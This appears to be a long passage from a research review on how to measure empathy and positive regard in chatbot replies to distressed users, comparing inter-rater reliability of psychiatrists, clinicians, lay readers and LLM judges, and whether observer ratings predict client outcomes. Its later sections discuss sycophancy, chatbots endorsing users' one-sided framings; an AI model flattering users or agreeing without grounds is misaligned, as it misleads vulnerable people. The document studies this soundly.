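The statistics don't support this conclusion as strongly as the paper suggests. Jafari and colleagues take a negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but alpha can also fall below zero when raters differ only in leniency. If one rater gave every reply a 5, another gave every reply a 4 and a third gave every reply a 3, alpha would be about −0.5, even though they never ranked two replies in opposite orders.

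The ICC of 0.204 also counts constant differences in leniency as error. For empathy and validation, the scores were on average about 0.60 points from the mean of the three psychiatrists, and the highest and lowest psychiatrists' averages were 1.24 points apart. From these published figures, we can estimate that constant differences in leniency account for roughly 40% to 75% of the variance due to disagreement. Without them, one psychiatrist's reliability would be about 0.3 to 0.5.

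That is still not good, but it overlaps the range of 0.4 to 0.65 for a single trained observer's overall rating of a therapist. So the psychiatrists were less unusual than an ICC of 0.204 suggests.

A constant gap between two experts' scores can come from different but reasonable standards. Expert C gave a high mark for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 92% of the replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

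But this disagreement would be easy to settle in the rubric. If it required an explicit reminder for any score above 2, A could apply that rule even while thinking it too strict. The psychiatrists would then agree on how to score the replies, though they would still disagree about what a chatbot ought to do. In the actual study, they may have followed their own clinical judgement more than the rubric, as Teta feared clinicians would.

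Some of the other evidence is ambiguous. Jafari and colleagues argue that C had a coherent outlook because C gave low scores for empathy and the highest scores for potential harm. That argument works only if a high score means more harm, but they say elsewhere that 5 is the best score on every scale. If so, C thought the replies less harmful than the other two did. C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 fit this second reading better, because under the first C would have rated almost every reply extremely dangerous. Either way, C was not simply harsh about everything, which supports the idea of different standards.

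Expert B's scores look more like a halo effect. B's empathy and boundary scores correlated at 0.90, although a reply's warmth has little to do with whether it explains the limits of AI. The correlation was 0.40 for Expert A and 0.05 for Expert C, whose boundary scores hardly varied.

The study can't separate principled disagreement from rating error, because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once. If A had rated 50 replies again a month later and scored many of them differently, inconsistency would explain some of the disagreement with B and C. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so a difference attributed to the safety-first approach might just reflect A's personality. Having several psychiatrists per outlook would show whether those who share an outlook agree more with each other than with the rest.

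The researchers also did not test longer training. The ninety minutes of training allowed about 11 minutes for each of the eight scales, far less than the lay therapists in Goa had. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that further calibration might help. Expert B also said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A short description of the user could reduce this problem by giving all three raters the same person to imagine.

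Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how lenient the raters are and what standards they apply. Ordinary inconsistency explains an unknown part of the rest. The study is good evidence that clinicians can still hold incompatible standards after a brief calibration session, but only weak evidence that they would do so after proper training on a more specific rubric.

### A safety rubric before and after revision

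VERA-MH, the test for which Bentley and colleagues checked their raters, shows how much agreement can change. It measures how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In the first trial, described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians with limited training rated simulated conversations on five scales. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave the same score 43% of the time, barely more than the 40% or so expected by chance, given how often they used each category.

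The developers then clarified the rubric and trained the raters more thoroughly. In the second study, clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, each with a definition, and their answers determined the rating on each scale. Six clinicians took part, with three rating each of 90 conversations. Their overall alpha was 0.77, and pairs of clinicians now disagreed only 17% of the time.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version in which the judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious failings. Once an answer reveals a failing, that answer sets the rating and the judge skips the remaining questions on that scale. Belli and colleagues credit this structure with making both clinicians and LLM judges more consistent. That is plausible, but nobody compared the old and new rubrics using the same raters and conversations,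 so the training could have helped just as much.

The revision also coincided with a large drop in the LLM judge's leniency. In the first trial, the judge gave the top rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians, and never gave the lowest. In the second, GPT-4o gave the top rating 28% of the time and the clinicians 31%. GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. Specific questions, such as whether the reply gave a crisis line, leave a judge less room to be lenient. Even so, the four LLM judges missed between 15% and 23% of the cases the clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

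With specific questions, one answer can move a rating from the top to the bottom. Raters disagreed less often, but more than a quarter of the remaining disagreements were between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and Bentley and colleagues warn that a shared workplace culture may have increased agreement. This is a reasonable concern, since Rennie and colleagues' raters from two institutions differed in their average empathy scores by about one standard deviation.

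### Which of these studies measured empathy

Only one of the five VERA-MH scales, the one for supportive conversation, comes close to measuring empathy or positive regard. To get its best rating, a chatbot must be collaborative and suitably validate the user's experience, and it gets the worst rating if it blames or shames the user. The 0.77 figure combines this scale with others that cover more concrete matters, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and gave appropriate crisis resources.

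Jha and colleagues measured empathy using the MITI's overall rating from 1 to 5. Their two coders reached an ICC of 0.90 and gave exactly the same score 71% of the time. Most of the transcripts they coded contained replies by language models, so this high agreement seems to directly contradict the psychiatrist study.

The sample explains at least some of the difference. Of the 100 transcripts, 85 came from therapists or models trying to follow motivational interviewing. The researchers generated the other 15 by instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to be directive, impatient and corrective, so that the coders would see some bad practice. Including these transcripts was a sensible way to test whether coders recognise confrontation, but it made high ICCs much easier to reach.

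For a developer choosing between two competent chatbots, the ICC that matters is the one among the 85 good transcripts. Suppose the two coders never differed by more than a point on empathy. If the 15 bad transcripts scored three points lower than the good ones on average, an overall ICC of 0.90 would correspond to an ICC of only about 0.4 among the good ones. If the bad transcripts scored 2.5 points lower, the ICC among the good ones would be about 0.75. The true figure could be anywhere in that range or slightly outside it.

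The benchmark *When Empathy Misses the Goal* also reports high agreement, but it measures a different quality, whether warmth has replaced the help a user asked for. Raters apply a deletion test: they mentally remove every purely supportive sentence and judge what is left. For example, a user who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. If the chatbot tells them to take time to process it and reach out to friends, almost nothing is left after the deletion.

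The benchmark's two authors scored all 4,134 replies themselves. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* acknowledges that two people who wrote a rubric together are almost certain to agree. Two outside raters, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, provide better evidence. On 191 replies, their weighted kappa was 0.79 for displacement and 0.89 for whether the reply served the user's goal. The paper does not describe them as clinicians, which suggests that people can apply a clear rubric reliably without clinical expertise. LLM judges were less reliable on displacement, with a kappa of only 0.49 against the outside raters.

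In a side experiment, two people rated 80 replies for displacement and for three kinds of flattery. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 for displacement but only 0.31 for how much the reply validated the user, the quality closest to empathy or regard.

| Study | Raters | Reported agreement | Relation to empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | ICC 0.20 | Rated warmth and validation directly |
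| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians from one company | Alpha 0.77 | One related scale out of five |
| Jha and colleagues | Two clinicians | ICC 0.90 | Rated empathy directly, in a sample with deliberately bad transcripts |
| *When Empathy Misses the Goal* | Two paid participants | Kappa 0.79 to 0.89 | Rated usefulness, not empathy |

The two highest-agreement results for chatbots from carefully specified rubrics therefore provide little evidence about empathy. Jha and colleagues' study is an exception. It shows that two clinicians can learn to distinguish very empathic transcripts from very unempathic ones, but how well they can distinguish good transcripts from slightly better ones is still uncertain.

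### Rubrics of countable features

A rubric can also reduce disagreement between LLM judges. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 49 models on short conversations about problems such as grief and loneliness. LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 10 on qualities that included advice restraint, which means holding back advice when appropriate.

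Each judge gave nearly the same scores when it rated a conversation again. The researchers' measure of noise was 0.095 between runs of one judge and 1.439 between different judges, about 15 times as large. Bentley and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98 between repeated runs and 0.78 between four judges. Running one judge five times therefore does little to remove its biases, and a developer would learn more from five different judges.

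Huang and colleagues then rewrote a rubric so that judges counted features instead of forming an impression. The spread between strong judges' scores fell by 85%, and they gave identical scores in 19 of 20 cases. The scores of a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B, barely changed. The researchers conclude that a better rubric can fix disagreement caused by vague wording but can't make up for a judge's lack of ability. Twenty cases are too few to show how large the effect is, but its direction is consistent with the experience with VERA-MH.

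Scoring each quality separately can help find specific faults. Scores for restraint in giving advice fell by 2.44 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, while the average across nine qualities fell by only 0.32. A developer who looked only at the average would probably have missed this change, which many distressed users would notice. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to listen without solving the problem, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points.

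But a count can miss what makes a reply empathic. Jha and colleagues compared three models with an addiction psychiatrist's real sessions. At least 96% of each model's reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's, so the models were better by the MITI's standards. They acknowledge that this may be an artefact of the measurement, because "yeah" can be more natural and helpful than a complex reflection but isn't coded. The psychiatrist's typical turn was seven words long, and the models' were 27 to 46.

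In one session, a client whose father had been an alcoholic said he hadn't smoked or drunk until he graduated and had been more into sports. The psychiatrist said "Okay." Gemini 2.5 Pro's version of the reply was that the client had made "a very conscious choice" to go in a different direction from his father. This counts as a complex reflection, and it may be perceptive, but the client hadn't described a choice about his father and might never have thought of it that way. A coder who counts complex reflections would credit the sentence whether or not it was true.

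The risk increases if a developer trains a model to raise the count. The easiest way to raise it is to add a reflection to every reply, even when the user needed only a brief sign of attention. Counts of behaviour were already an imperfect guide to empathy in human therapists.

Better questions would tie the reply to the user's message. A rubric could include these:

- Does the reply name a feeling that the user expressed or clearly implied?
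- Does it attribute a feeling or motive to the user without support in the message?
- Does it contradict the user's account of how they feel?
- Does it give advice that the user didn't want?

In the example of the woman whose sister had stopped speaking to her, a judge would answer yes to the first question for both replies. The reassuring reply ("You're not a terrible person") would also get a yes to the third, because she had said she felt like one. Stock phrases are less likely to satisfy the first three questions, because a judge has to read the user's message to answer them.

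Specific questions still leave some judgement to the rater, who has to decide what the user "clearly implied". It is probably safest to keep an overall empathy rating alongside them, as the MITI does alongside its counts. If a model's counts rise but its overall rating doesn't, the model may have learned to satisfy the checklist.

### Whether judges can be validated without people

Huang and colleagues go further and propose that developers can trust an automated measure of emotional support without checking it against human ratings. They argue that human raters reach a ceiling of about 0.45 in their correlation with one another, so people can't provide a stable standard. They offer three "certificates" in place of human ratings:

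1. Different families of LLM judges agree about how the models rank.
2. The main findings reappear with judges other than the one normally used.
3. The measure reproduces an ordering of models by capability that researchers already know.

The ceiling of 0.45 is poorly supported. The paper cites research on low agreement between annotators when it introduces the ceiling, but it doesn't derive the figure from that research or from ratings on the same rubric. Other studies don't suggest a fixed limit. Kumar and colleagues' experts had a median kappa of 0.58, and one observer's reliability on the Therapist Empathy Scale was about 0.82.

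A judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.45, a judge that captured everything the raters had in common could correlate with one of them at √0.45, or about 0.67. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five such raters would have a reliability of about 0.80, and a judge's correlation with that average could reach about 0.90.

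LLM judges benefit from averaging in the same way. The five judges had individual correlations between 0.47 and 0.63, and together they reached about 0.84. The paper describes this as at or above the human ceiling, but it compares a panel of five judges with a single person. The averaged ratings of five people with an individual reliability of 0.45 would do almost as well.

The certificates can help detect a bad measure. If judges disagree about which models are better, or a finding disappears when another judge repeats the test, a developer has good reason to distrust the measure. But a measure that passes isn't necessarily valid, because judges trained on similar text may favor the same stock phrases. The first two certificates also depend on the same five judges. The third shows that the measure is sensitive to capability, but this is weak evidence that it measures advice restraint, since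 the paper's main finding is that restraint doesn't reliably improve with capability.

The limited comparison with human ratings is not reassuring. On ESConv, a set of emotional-support conversations between people, the automated scores correlated about 0.40 with human ratings, and only 0.15 on a rank correlation that handles tied scores better. The human ratings seem to be the supporters' ratings of their own work, and most were high, so the low correlation may not mean the automated judges are inaccurate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates don't replace a human trial using the same rubric. Five people rating a few hundred varied replies would be enough to show whether the judges' empathy ratings resemble theirs.

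### Judges trained on human ratings

Developers can also train a judge on human ratings instead of relying on a rubric alone. Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They trained it on human ratings of replies to 8,000 mental health conversations and tested the resulting judge, TheraJudge, on 2,000 others.

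The judge's consistency ICC for empathy rose from 0.62 before training to 0.87 after ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the human scores, and to 0.93 with reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. The absolute-agreement ICC rose from 0.60 to 0.92, so the trained judge matched the level of the human scores as well as their order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best commercial judge on this scale, was nearly as consistent with the human ratings but much too lenient.

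These figures appear to describe average scores for nine models, as in Badawi and colleagues' earlier study with the same kind of data. The results for single replies are much weaker. TheraJudge's typical error, measured as the root mean square across seven scales, fell from 1.17 points before training to 0.82 after. The experts' empathy ratings in the earlier study had a standard deviation of 0.98, so a judge that gave every reply the average score would have had a typical error of about that size. Training made the judge only modestly better than this simple guess.

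Rahman and colleagues also report that three clinicians agreed 96% of the time about the quality of replies, but they first reduced the five-point scale to two categories, inadequate (1 or 2) and adequate (3 to 5). The replies had already gone through a process designed to improve them, and they averaged 4.54 for empathy. Nearly all were adequate, so the clinicians would have agreed most of the time by chance. They add that at least two of the three clinicians agreed in every case, but this is always true with three raters and two categories.

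Training works best for correcting leniency, but it also teaches the judge whatever standard the human raters used. If most of the ratings had come from Expert C, the judge would learn to mark down replies that don't remind users they are talking to an AI. High agreement with those ratings would show that the training had worked, but not that Expert C's standard was right.

### When to average and when to keep raters apart

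To preserve disagreement among raters, Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers first calculate reliability for each scale and average scores only where it is adequate. For the other scales, raters would declare their clinical outlook before they start, and the developer would keep a separate set of scores for each outlook. Replies on which the experts disagree would go to a person for review or prompt the system to behave more cautiously.

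This is good advice for disagreements about standards, but it would be wasteful for the rest. A simpler way to correct for differences in leniency is to have all the raters score the same replies, then subtract each rater's average before combining the scores. For empathy and validation in the psychiatrist study, that would remove about half of the disagreement. It wouldn't work if each rater had scored different replies, because a low average might mean the replies were worse. It also can't help when a developer needs to know whether a reply meets a fixed standard.

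Averaging raters' scores is the best way to handle random mistakes. If a developer kept every expert's scores separate, each set would be only as reliable as a single rater, and many apparent differences of principle would be due to chance. Having at least two raters per outlook would guard against this. If two safety-first psychiatrists agree with each other much more than with an engagement-focused one, their outlook is worth scoring separately. Otherwise, the developer learns little from labeling them safety-first.

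When two psychiatrists rate a reply two points apart, the reply may be hard to rate or one of them may have slipped, so both should rate it again before anyone draws conclusions from the gap. A review of contested replies should also include some that the psychiatrists agreed on, since a blind spot they share won't show up as disagreement.

Separate scores don't remove the need to choose, because a chatbot sends a user in distress one reply, and that reply will suit some outlooks better than others. A crisis line might reasonably give more weight to Expert A's concern about harm, and a service for people reluctant to seek help might give more to Expert B's concern about coldness. A general-purpose chatbot serves both groups, often without knowing which one a user belongs to.

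## Do observers' ratings match clients, users and outcomes?

Raters who agree may share a mistaken standard. For example, three psychologists who all regard advice as a failure of empathy would mark a chatbot down for suggesting what a user might write to her estranged sister, even if the user felt it understood what she needed.

Observers' ratings can be checked against what the recipient experienced and whether the recipient got better. Barrett-Lennard distinguished between expressed and received empathy, so observers and recipients may disagree. Therapy researchers have been measuring that disagreement since the 1960s.

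### Six measures of the same counsellors

For a 1970 dissertation, *A Comparison of Different Approaches to the Measurement of Counselor Empathy*, Kurtz measured the empathy of 31 counsellors at Michigan State University in six ways, using one client per counsellor. In two measures, counsellors predicted how their clients would describe themselves. The third was a multiple-choice test about filmed interviews. For the fourth, two judges rated recordings on Carkhuff's scale. For the last two, client and counsellor each filled in the empathy items of Barrett-Lennard's inventory after the third interview. Kurtz and the dissertation's supervisor, Donald Grummon, published the study in 1972.

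None of the correlations among the six measures was statistically significant. Three of them compare viewpoints directly:

| Viewpoints compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Clients and judges | 0.31 |
| Clients and counsellors | 0.20 |
| Counsellors and judges | −0.24 |

Kurtz concluded that the measures were unrelated, but 31 pairs are too few to show that. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.05 to 0.60, so clients and judges may have agreed moderately or not at all. The counsellors also all had a doctorate or were working towards one, and people of similar skill are hard to rank.

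Clients' ratings best predicted how the counselling turned out. They accounted for 44% of the variance in rated improvement on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire clients completed before and after counselling, and 30% of the variance in a combined outcome score. The judges' empathy ratings correlated positively with all six outcomes, but only one correlation was significant.

Clients' empathy ratings may partly reflect how much they liked the counsellor. The ratings correlated 0.83 with a questionnaire about how positively clients felt toward the counsellor. Kurtz could not tell whether clients came to like counsellors who understood them, or felt understood because they already liked the counsellor. Clients also supplied most of the outcome data, so a client who was fond of the counsellor might have reported both more empathy and more progress.

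### Judges and clients with the same questionnaire

Kurtz's judges and clients used different scales, which could have lowered their agreement. In a 1972 thesis, Langer had a judge fill in the clients' questionnaire, with the items reworded for a third party. A second judge rated the same interviews on Carkhuff's scale. Almost all of the 24 clients came from Kurtz's sample, so the thesis re-examines the same counselling and is not an independent replication.

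| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Client and judge, both using the inventory | 0.46 after the third interview, 0.42 at the end |
| Judge using the inventory and judge using Carkhuff's scale | 0.11 |
| Client using the inventory and judge using Carkhuff's scale | −0.04 after the third interview, −0.13 at the end |

The choice of scale seems to have mattered more than who filled it in. A judge and a client using the same questionnaire agreed better (0.46) than two judges using different scales (0.11). But with only 24 clients, the 95% intervals around these figures overlap widely, and each scale had only one judge, whose personal quirks could have greatly affected the scores. When Langer re-rated some of the tapes with the inventory, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.63.

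The clients' ratings predicted three of the six outcomes, while neither judge's ratings predicted any. Langer took this as support for Rogers's view that empathy works only if the client perceives it. Another explanation is that the clients had more evidence. They attended about 12 interviews on average, while the judge using the inventory heard about 50 minutes from each case. Clients' ratings at the end might also reflect how well things had gone, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their ratings after the third interview predicted the same three outcomes.

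Truax and Carkhuff, by contrast, thought that a therapist's empathy could help clients who didn't notice it, and they doubted that severely disturbed patients could judge it well. Langer reviews some evidence that supports them. In a 1966 study of group therapy with psychiatric inpatients and young offenders, Truax found that observers' ratings of empathy, warmth and genuineness correlated about 0.40 with outcome, compared with 0.25 for the patients' own ratings. The Michigan clients were students who had sought counselling themselves, and Kurtz suggested that clients like these might be better able to report what they perceived.

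Even severely ill patients sometimes agree with observers, though. In Rogers and colleagues' large 1967 study of hospitalised patients with schizophrenia, patients' and observers' ratings of empathy correlated at 0.71 early in therapy and 0.38 at the end.

For the University of Waikato thesis *Empathic Understanding* (1984), Yeoman videotaped 60 sessions by 24 pairs of counsellors and clients. Clients and counsellors filled in Barrett-Lennard's inventory, while observers, supervisors and counsellors used a version of the Truax and Carkhuff scale. Both instruments were highly reliable but appeared to measure different constructs. A factor analysis suggested that ratings from different viewpoints should also be treated separately, even when they came from the same instrument.

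This doesn't contradict Langer's result, because Yeoman's clients and observers used different instruments. Together, the two theses suggest that a shared questionnaire can bring judges' and clients' ratings closer, but not close enough for one to replace the other.

Yeoman also found that clients who felt similar to their counsellors gave them much higher empathy ratings. Counsellors' own sense of similarity was unrelated to the empathy ratings given by counsellors, observers or supervisors. A chatbot that copied a user's slang and opinions might likewise get higher ratings from that user without understanding them any better.

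### Therapists' accounts of their own sessions

Therapists know what they were trying to do, which clients and observers can't see. Marino, Porter and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy*, compared 18 therapists' accounts of their sessions with trained observers' ratings of 165 recordings from a New York clinic. The ratings covered how extensively therapists used seven family therapy techniques, not how empathic they were.

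For the total score, the ICC between therapists and observers was 0.76, which is excellent by the usual standards. The figures for individual techniques were mostly much lower:

| Technique | ICC | Observers' average | Therapists' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental monitoring and family rules | 0.72 | 2.32 | 2.55 |
| Family communication and attachment | 0.53 | 3.21 | 2.62 |
| Underlying family themes, such as trust | 0.31 | 1.70 | 2.66 |
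| Normal adolescent development | 0.30 | 1.54 | 2.34 |

Therapists gave themselves too much credit for some techniques and too little for others, and these errors partly cancelled out in the total. Therapists and observers agreed most on parental monitoring, where a conversation about curfews is easy to recognise. They agreed poorly on underlying themes, where the therapist may have been thinking about trust while the family talked about chores.

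Therapists overestimated their total use of the techniques when they saw one person alone, but not significantly when several family members were present. Marino and colleagues had expected the reverse. They suggest that therapists may have scored their intentions, which become visible when family members interact in the room. The therapists also chose which sessions to submit, and their less successful sessions might have shown larger gaps.

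Therapists' ratings of their own empathy seem to match observers' ratings even less well. In the 1967 schizophrenia study, therapists' self-ratings correlated −0.53 with the judges' ratings early in therapy and 0.02 at the end.

### Empathy and treatment outcome

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples totalling 6,138 clients. It found an average correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome (95% interval 0.23 to 0.33), equivalent to about 8% of the variance in outcome. Of two clients chosen at random, the one whose therapist got the higher empathy rating will have the better outcome about 59% of the time.

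Ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than tests of empathic accuracy, in which therapists guess what a client is thinking or feeling. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, by Elliott and colleagues in 2011, found a correlation of 0.31 between empathy and outcome, and clients' and observers' ratings predicted outcome better than therapists' own. So observers' ratings contain information about how clients fare. But observers and clients may notice different things, since two measures can each correlate 0.28 with outcome without correlating with each other.

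Another 2018 meta-analysis, by Farber and colleagues, also reports an effect of 0.28 for positive regard, but on a different scale, Hedges' g, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. The empathy result is 0.58 on that scale, so the link with outcome is only about half as strong for positive regard. As a correlation, the positive regard effect is about 0.14.

Who does the rating seems to matter less for the therapeutic alliance, the bond between therapist and client. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) found in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* that its link with outcome was consistent whoever rated the alliance.

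None of these correlations shows that empathy caused clients to improve. Open, motivated clients are easier to understand and may also recover faster with any therapist. Clients who start to feel better may then see their therapist as more understanding. Therapists who understand their clients may also be better at other parts of therapy.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by measuring empathy early and adjusting for any improvement that came before it. They can also test whether therapists with higher average empathy ratings have better average results, or whether ratings and results are related only among clients of the same therapist. The second pattern would mean that clients who feel better understood tend to recover more, but it would give no reason to prefer one therapist to another. Likewise, if users who feel better understood by a chatbot also improve more, that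 doesn't show that its model is better than other models.

An experiment would be more convincing, but it is hard to design for psychotherapy. *Healing in a Social Context* (2021) contrasts therapy with medicine, where researchers can give a placebo pill in a warm or cold manner and attribute any difference to the manner, because the pill does nothing. A therapist can't deliver a technique without a relationship, so researchers can't separate the two in the same way. Random assignment is at least practical with chatbots, since a developer can give different users a warmer or cooler version of one model. If users of the warmer version did better, the warmth or something that came with it would have caused the difference.

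The correlation of 0.28 doesn't extend to empathic reflections. Their presence was virtually unrelated to effectiveness in the 2023 meta-analysis by Elliott and co-workers. If a developer replaces an overall empathy rating with a count of reflections, raters may therefore agree more on a score that is no longer linked to outcome.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Evidence of this kind is scarcer for chatbots. *What Users Cannot See* compares trained annotators, LLM judges and lay readers on the same replies. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies for nine behaviours, which a factor analysis grouped into three constructs.

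| Construct | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming the user, affirming the user's worth |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, disputing the user's view of who is to blame |
| Endorse | Agreeing with the user's view of causes and motives, agreeing about who is to blame, intensifying the emotion |

The model was more soothing in both roles than with no role, by 0.35 standard deviations as a friend and 0.48 as a therapist. As a friend, it also scored higher on Endorse (by 0.21), which the paper defines as "agreement with a user's causal or moral framing", and reframed slightly less. As a therapist, it endorsed less (by 0.10) and reframed more.

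Two annotators from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults recruited online scored those and 30 others.

| Comparison | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two experts (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen and the experts' mean (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and the experts' mean (kappa) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay readers' mean and the experts' mean (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
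| One lay reader (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Present according to both experts, and marked by most lay readers | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Absent according to both experts, and left unmarked by most lay readers | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The experts agreed well about soothing and much less about endorsement (agreeing with the user's interpretation), although the 95% interval for endorsement is very wide, from 0.04 to 0.64. Some of the disagreement may come from the rubric. Raters first decide whether a behaviour is present and then grade it from 1 to 4, but the lowest grade for endorsement is "No endorsement", so a rater following the instructions can mark endorsement as present and then grade it as absent.

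The paper emphasises that lay readers missed 40% of the endorsements that both experts had marked. That figure is based on only 30 cases and partly reflects caution. Lay readers marked endorsement in 60% of the cases where it was present and 14% of those where it was absent, a difference of 46 percentage points. The difference was similar for Soothe (45 points) and Reframe (47 points). So lay readers detected endorsement about as well as Soothe and Reframe, but they needed more evidence before marking it.

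Lay readers agreed very little about how strong the endorsement was, with a single-reader ICC of 0.08. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the three or so ratings of each reply gives a reliability of only about 0.2. With ratings that noisy, a kappa of 0.41 with the experts is about as high as anyone could expect. Averaging ratings from 20 lay readers per reply would raise the reliability to about 0.63, so a developer might get useful ratings of endorsement that way.

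### Whether people prefer endorsement

The lay readers rated the three versions almost equally helpful, at 2.73 with no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, on a scale from 0 to 4. They also rated the versions about equally desirable. The versions differed in how much they endorsed the user, but readers' overall ratings did not reflect this. *What Users Cannot See* concludes that ratings based on preference can miss such differences.

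This is weaker evidence about preferences than it seems, because it compares roles, not replies that endorse the user's interpretation with replies that don't. Across the full set, the friend agreed with the user's interpretation 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Even if agreement made a reply seem a whole point more helpful, it would raise the friend's average by only 0.13, assuming the same gap held in the replies that lay readers saw. The study's estimate of the difference is 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so the readers may have been indifferent to endorsement or liked it a great deal.

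The readers were judging replies to strangers' posts, so they were not users either, despite the paper's title. Someone who has just written "she's doing this to punish me" has more at stake in being told they are right. They might like endorsement more than a stranger would, but they might also notice feigned agreement. To find out, researchers would have to collect ratings from the people who wrote the posts.

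### Accepting a person without agreeing

The distinction between Soothe and Endorse can help raters separate positive regard from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users too readily. In an earlier example, a user had read her partner's messages while he slept because she was scared he was leaving. A reply can accept her, agree with her belief about him, do both, or do neither:

| Reply | Accepts her | Agrees that he was leaving |
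|---|---|---|
| "I can hear how frightened you were. What made you think he might go?" | Yes | No |
| "You poor thing. He was obviously on his way out." | Yes | Yes |
| "He probably was leaving, and I can see why." | No | Yes |
| "You had no reason to suspect him, and spying is pathetic." | No | No |

In GPT-5.6's replies, the correlation between how comforting a reply was (the Soothe factor) and how far it took the user's side (the Endorse factor) was only 0.04. A rater who infers acceptance from agreement, or the reverse, will therefore often be wrong.

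One way to tell them apart is to imagine the other person in the story reading the reply. The partner could hardly object to "I can hear how frightened you were", which describes only her feelings, but he could object to "He was obviously on his way out", because the chatbot has heard only her side and can't know that.

However, Endorse doesn't cover every kind of flattery. The user who refused her sister a loan blamed herself. The reassurance "You're not a terrible person. You did the right thing" contradicts her view, so it counts toward Reframe under the rubric, while a cruel reply agreeing that she was a terrible person would count toward Endorse. A developer who wants to catch excessive approval therefore needs to ask separately whether the reply praises or excuses the user without good grounds.

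The rubric's highest grade for affirming a user's worth is "Unconditional regard", which requires a reply to state that the person's worth doesn't depend on how they behaved. A model can write this and still respond coldly when the user admits to stealing, so the grade only measures whether a reply claims unconditional regard. Matched prompts that vary the user's conduct are a better test of whether the model's regard depends on that conduct.

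*What Users Cannot See* acknowledges that moral agreement may be right for someone who has been treated unfairly. If a user describes being hit by a partner, for example, a reply that stays neutral about who was wrong would be a bad one. Raters using the paper's rubric record whether the reply agrees with the user, not whether that agreement is justified. Someone still has to judge whether it is justified, and the experts agreed with each other only modestly on the simpler question, which suggests that this judgement will be difficult.

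### Whose judgement should count

The strongest reason to treat the recipient's experience as the standard is that only the recipient has access to it. If a user says a reply left her feeling alone, experts who found it deeply empathic are wrong about the empathy she received. Observers can also be poor stand-ins for recipients, and training doesn't necessarily help. In Kumar and colleagues' data, crowdworkers matched support-seekers' own ratings better than experts did.

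But clients can feel understood when they are not, and Kurtz's correlation of 0.83 suggests that they have trouble separating feeling understood from liking. Recipients also have trouble spotting some errors. A user who is convinced that her sister is punishing her will probably find a chatbot perceptive for agreeing, while a trained observer can see that her message contains no evidence of punishment.

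The experts in *What Users Cannot See* identified a behaviour that could plausibly make a quarrel worse, though they often disagreed about how much of it was present. Their judgement is a good reason to investigate a model that endorses a lot, but it doesn't establish that trained observers see harms that recipients miss, because the study did not measure what happened to anyone after reading a reply.

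The two positions conflict less if users and observers each rate what they are best suited to judge. Users should rate whether a reply made them feel understood and accepted. Trained observers, or LLM judges checked against them, should rate whether the reply claimed more than the user's message supports. Averaging the two ratings would hide the replies that matter most, those that users love and observers distrust.

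For those replies, a developer needs to know what happened to the user afterwards. It could randomly assign consenting users to a version of the model that endorses more or one that endorses less, then ask them again after a month. A user who was told that her sister will come round may rate the reply highly that evening, but think differently if her sister still hasn't called.
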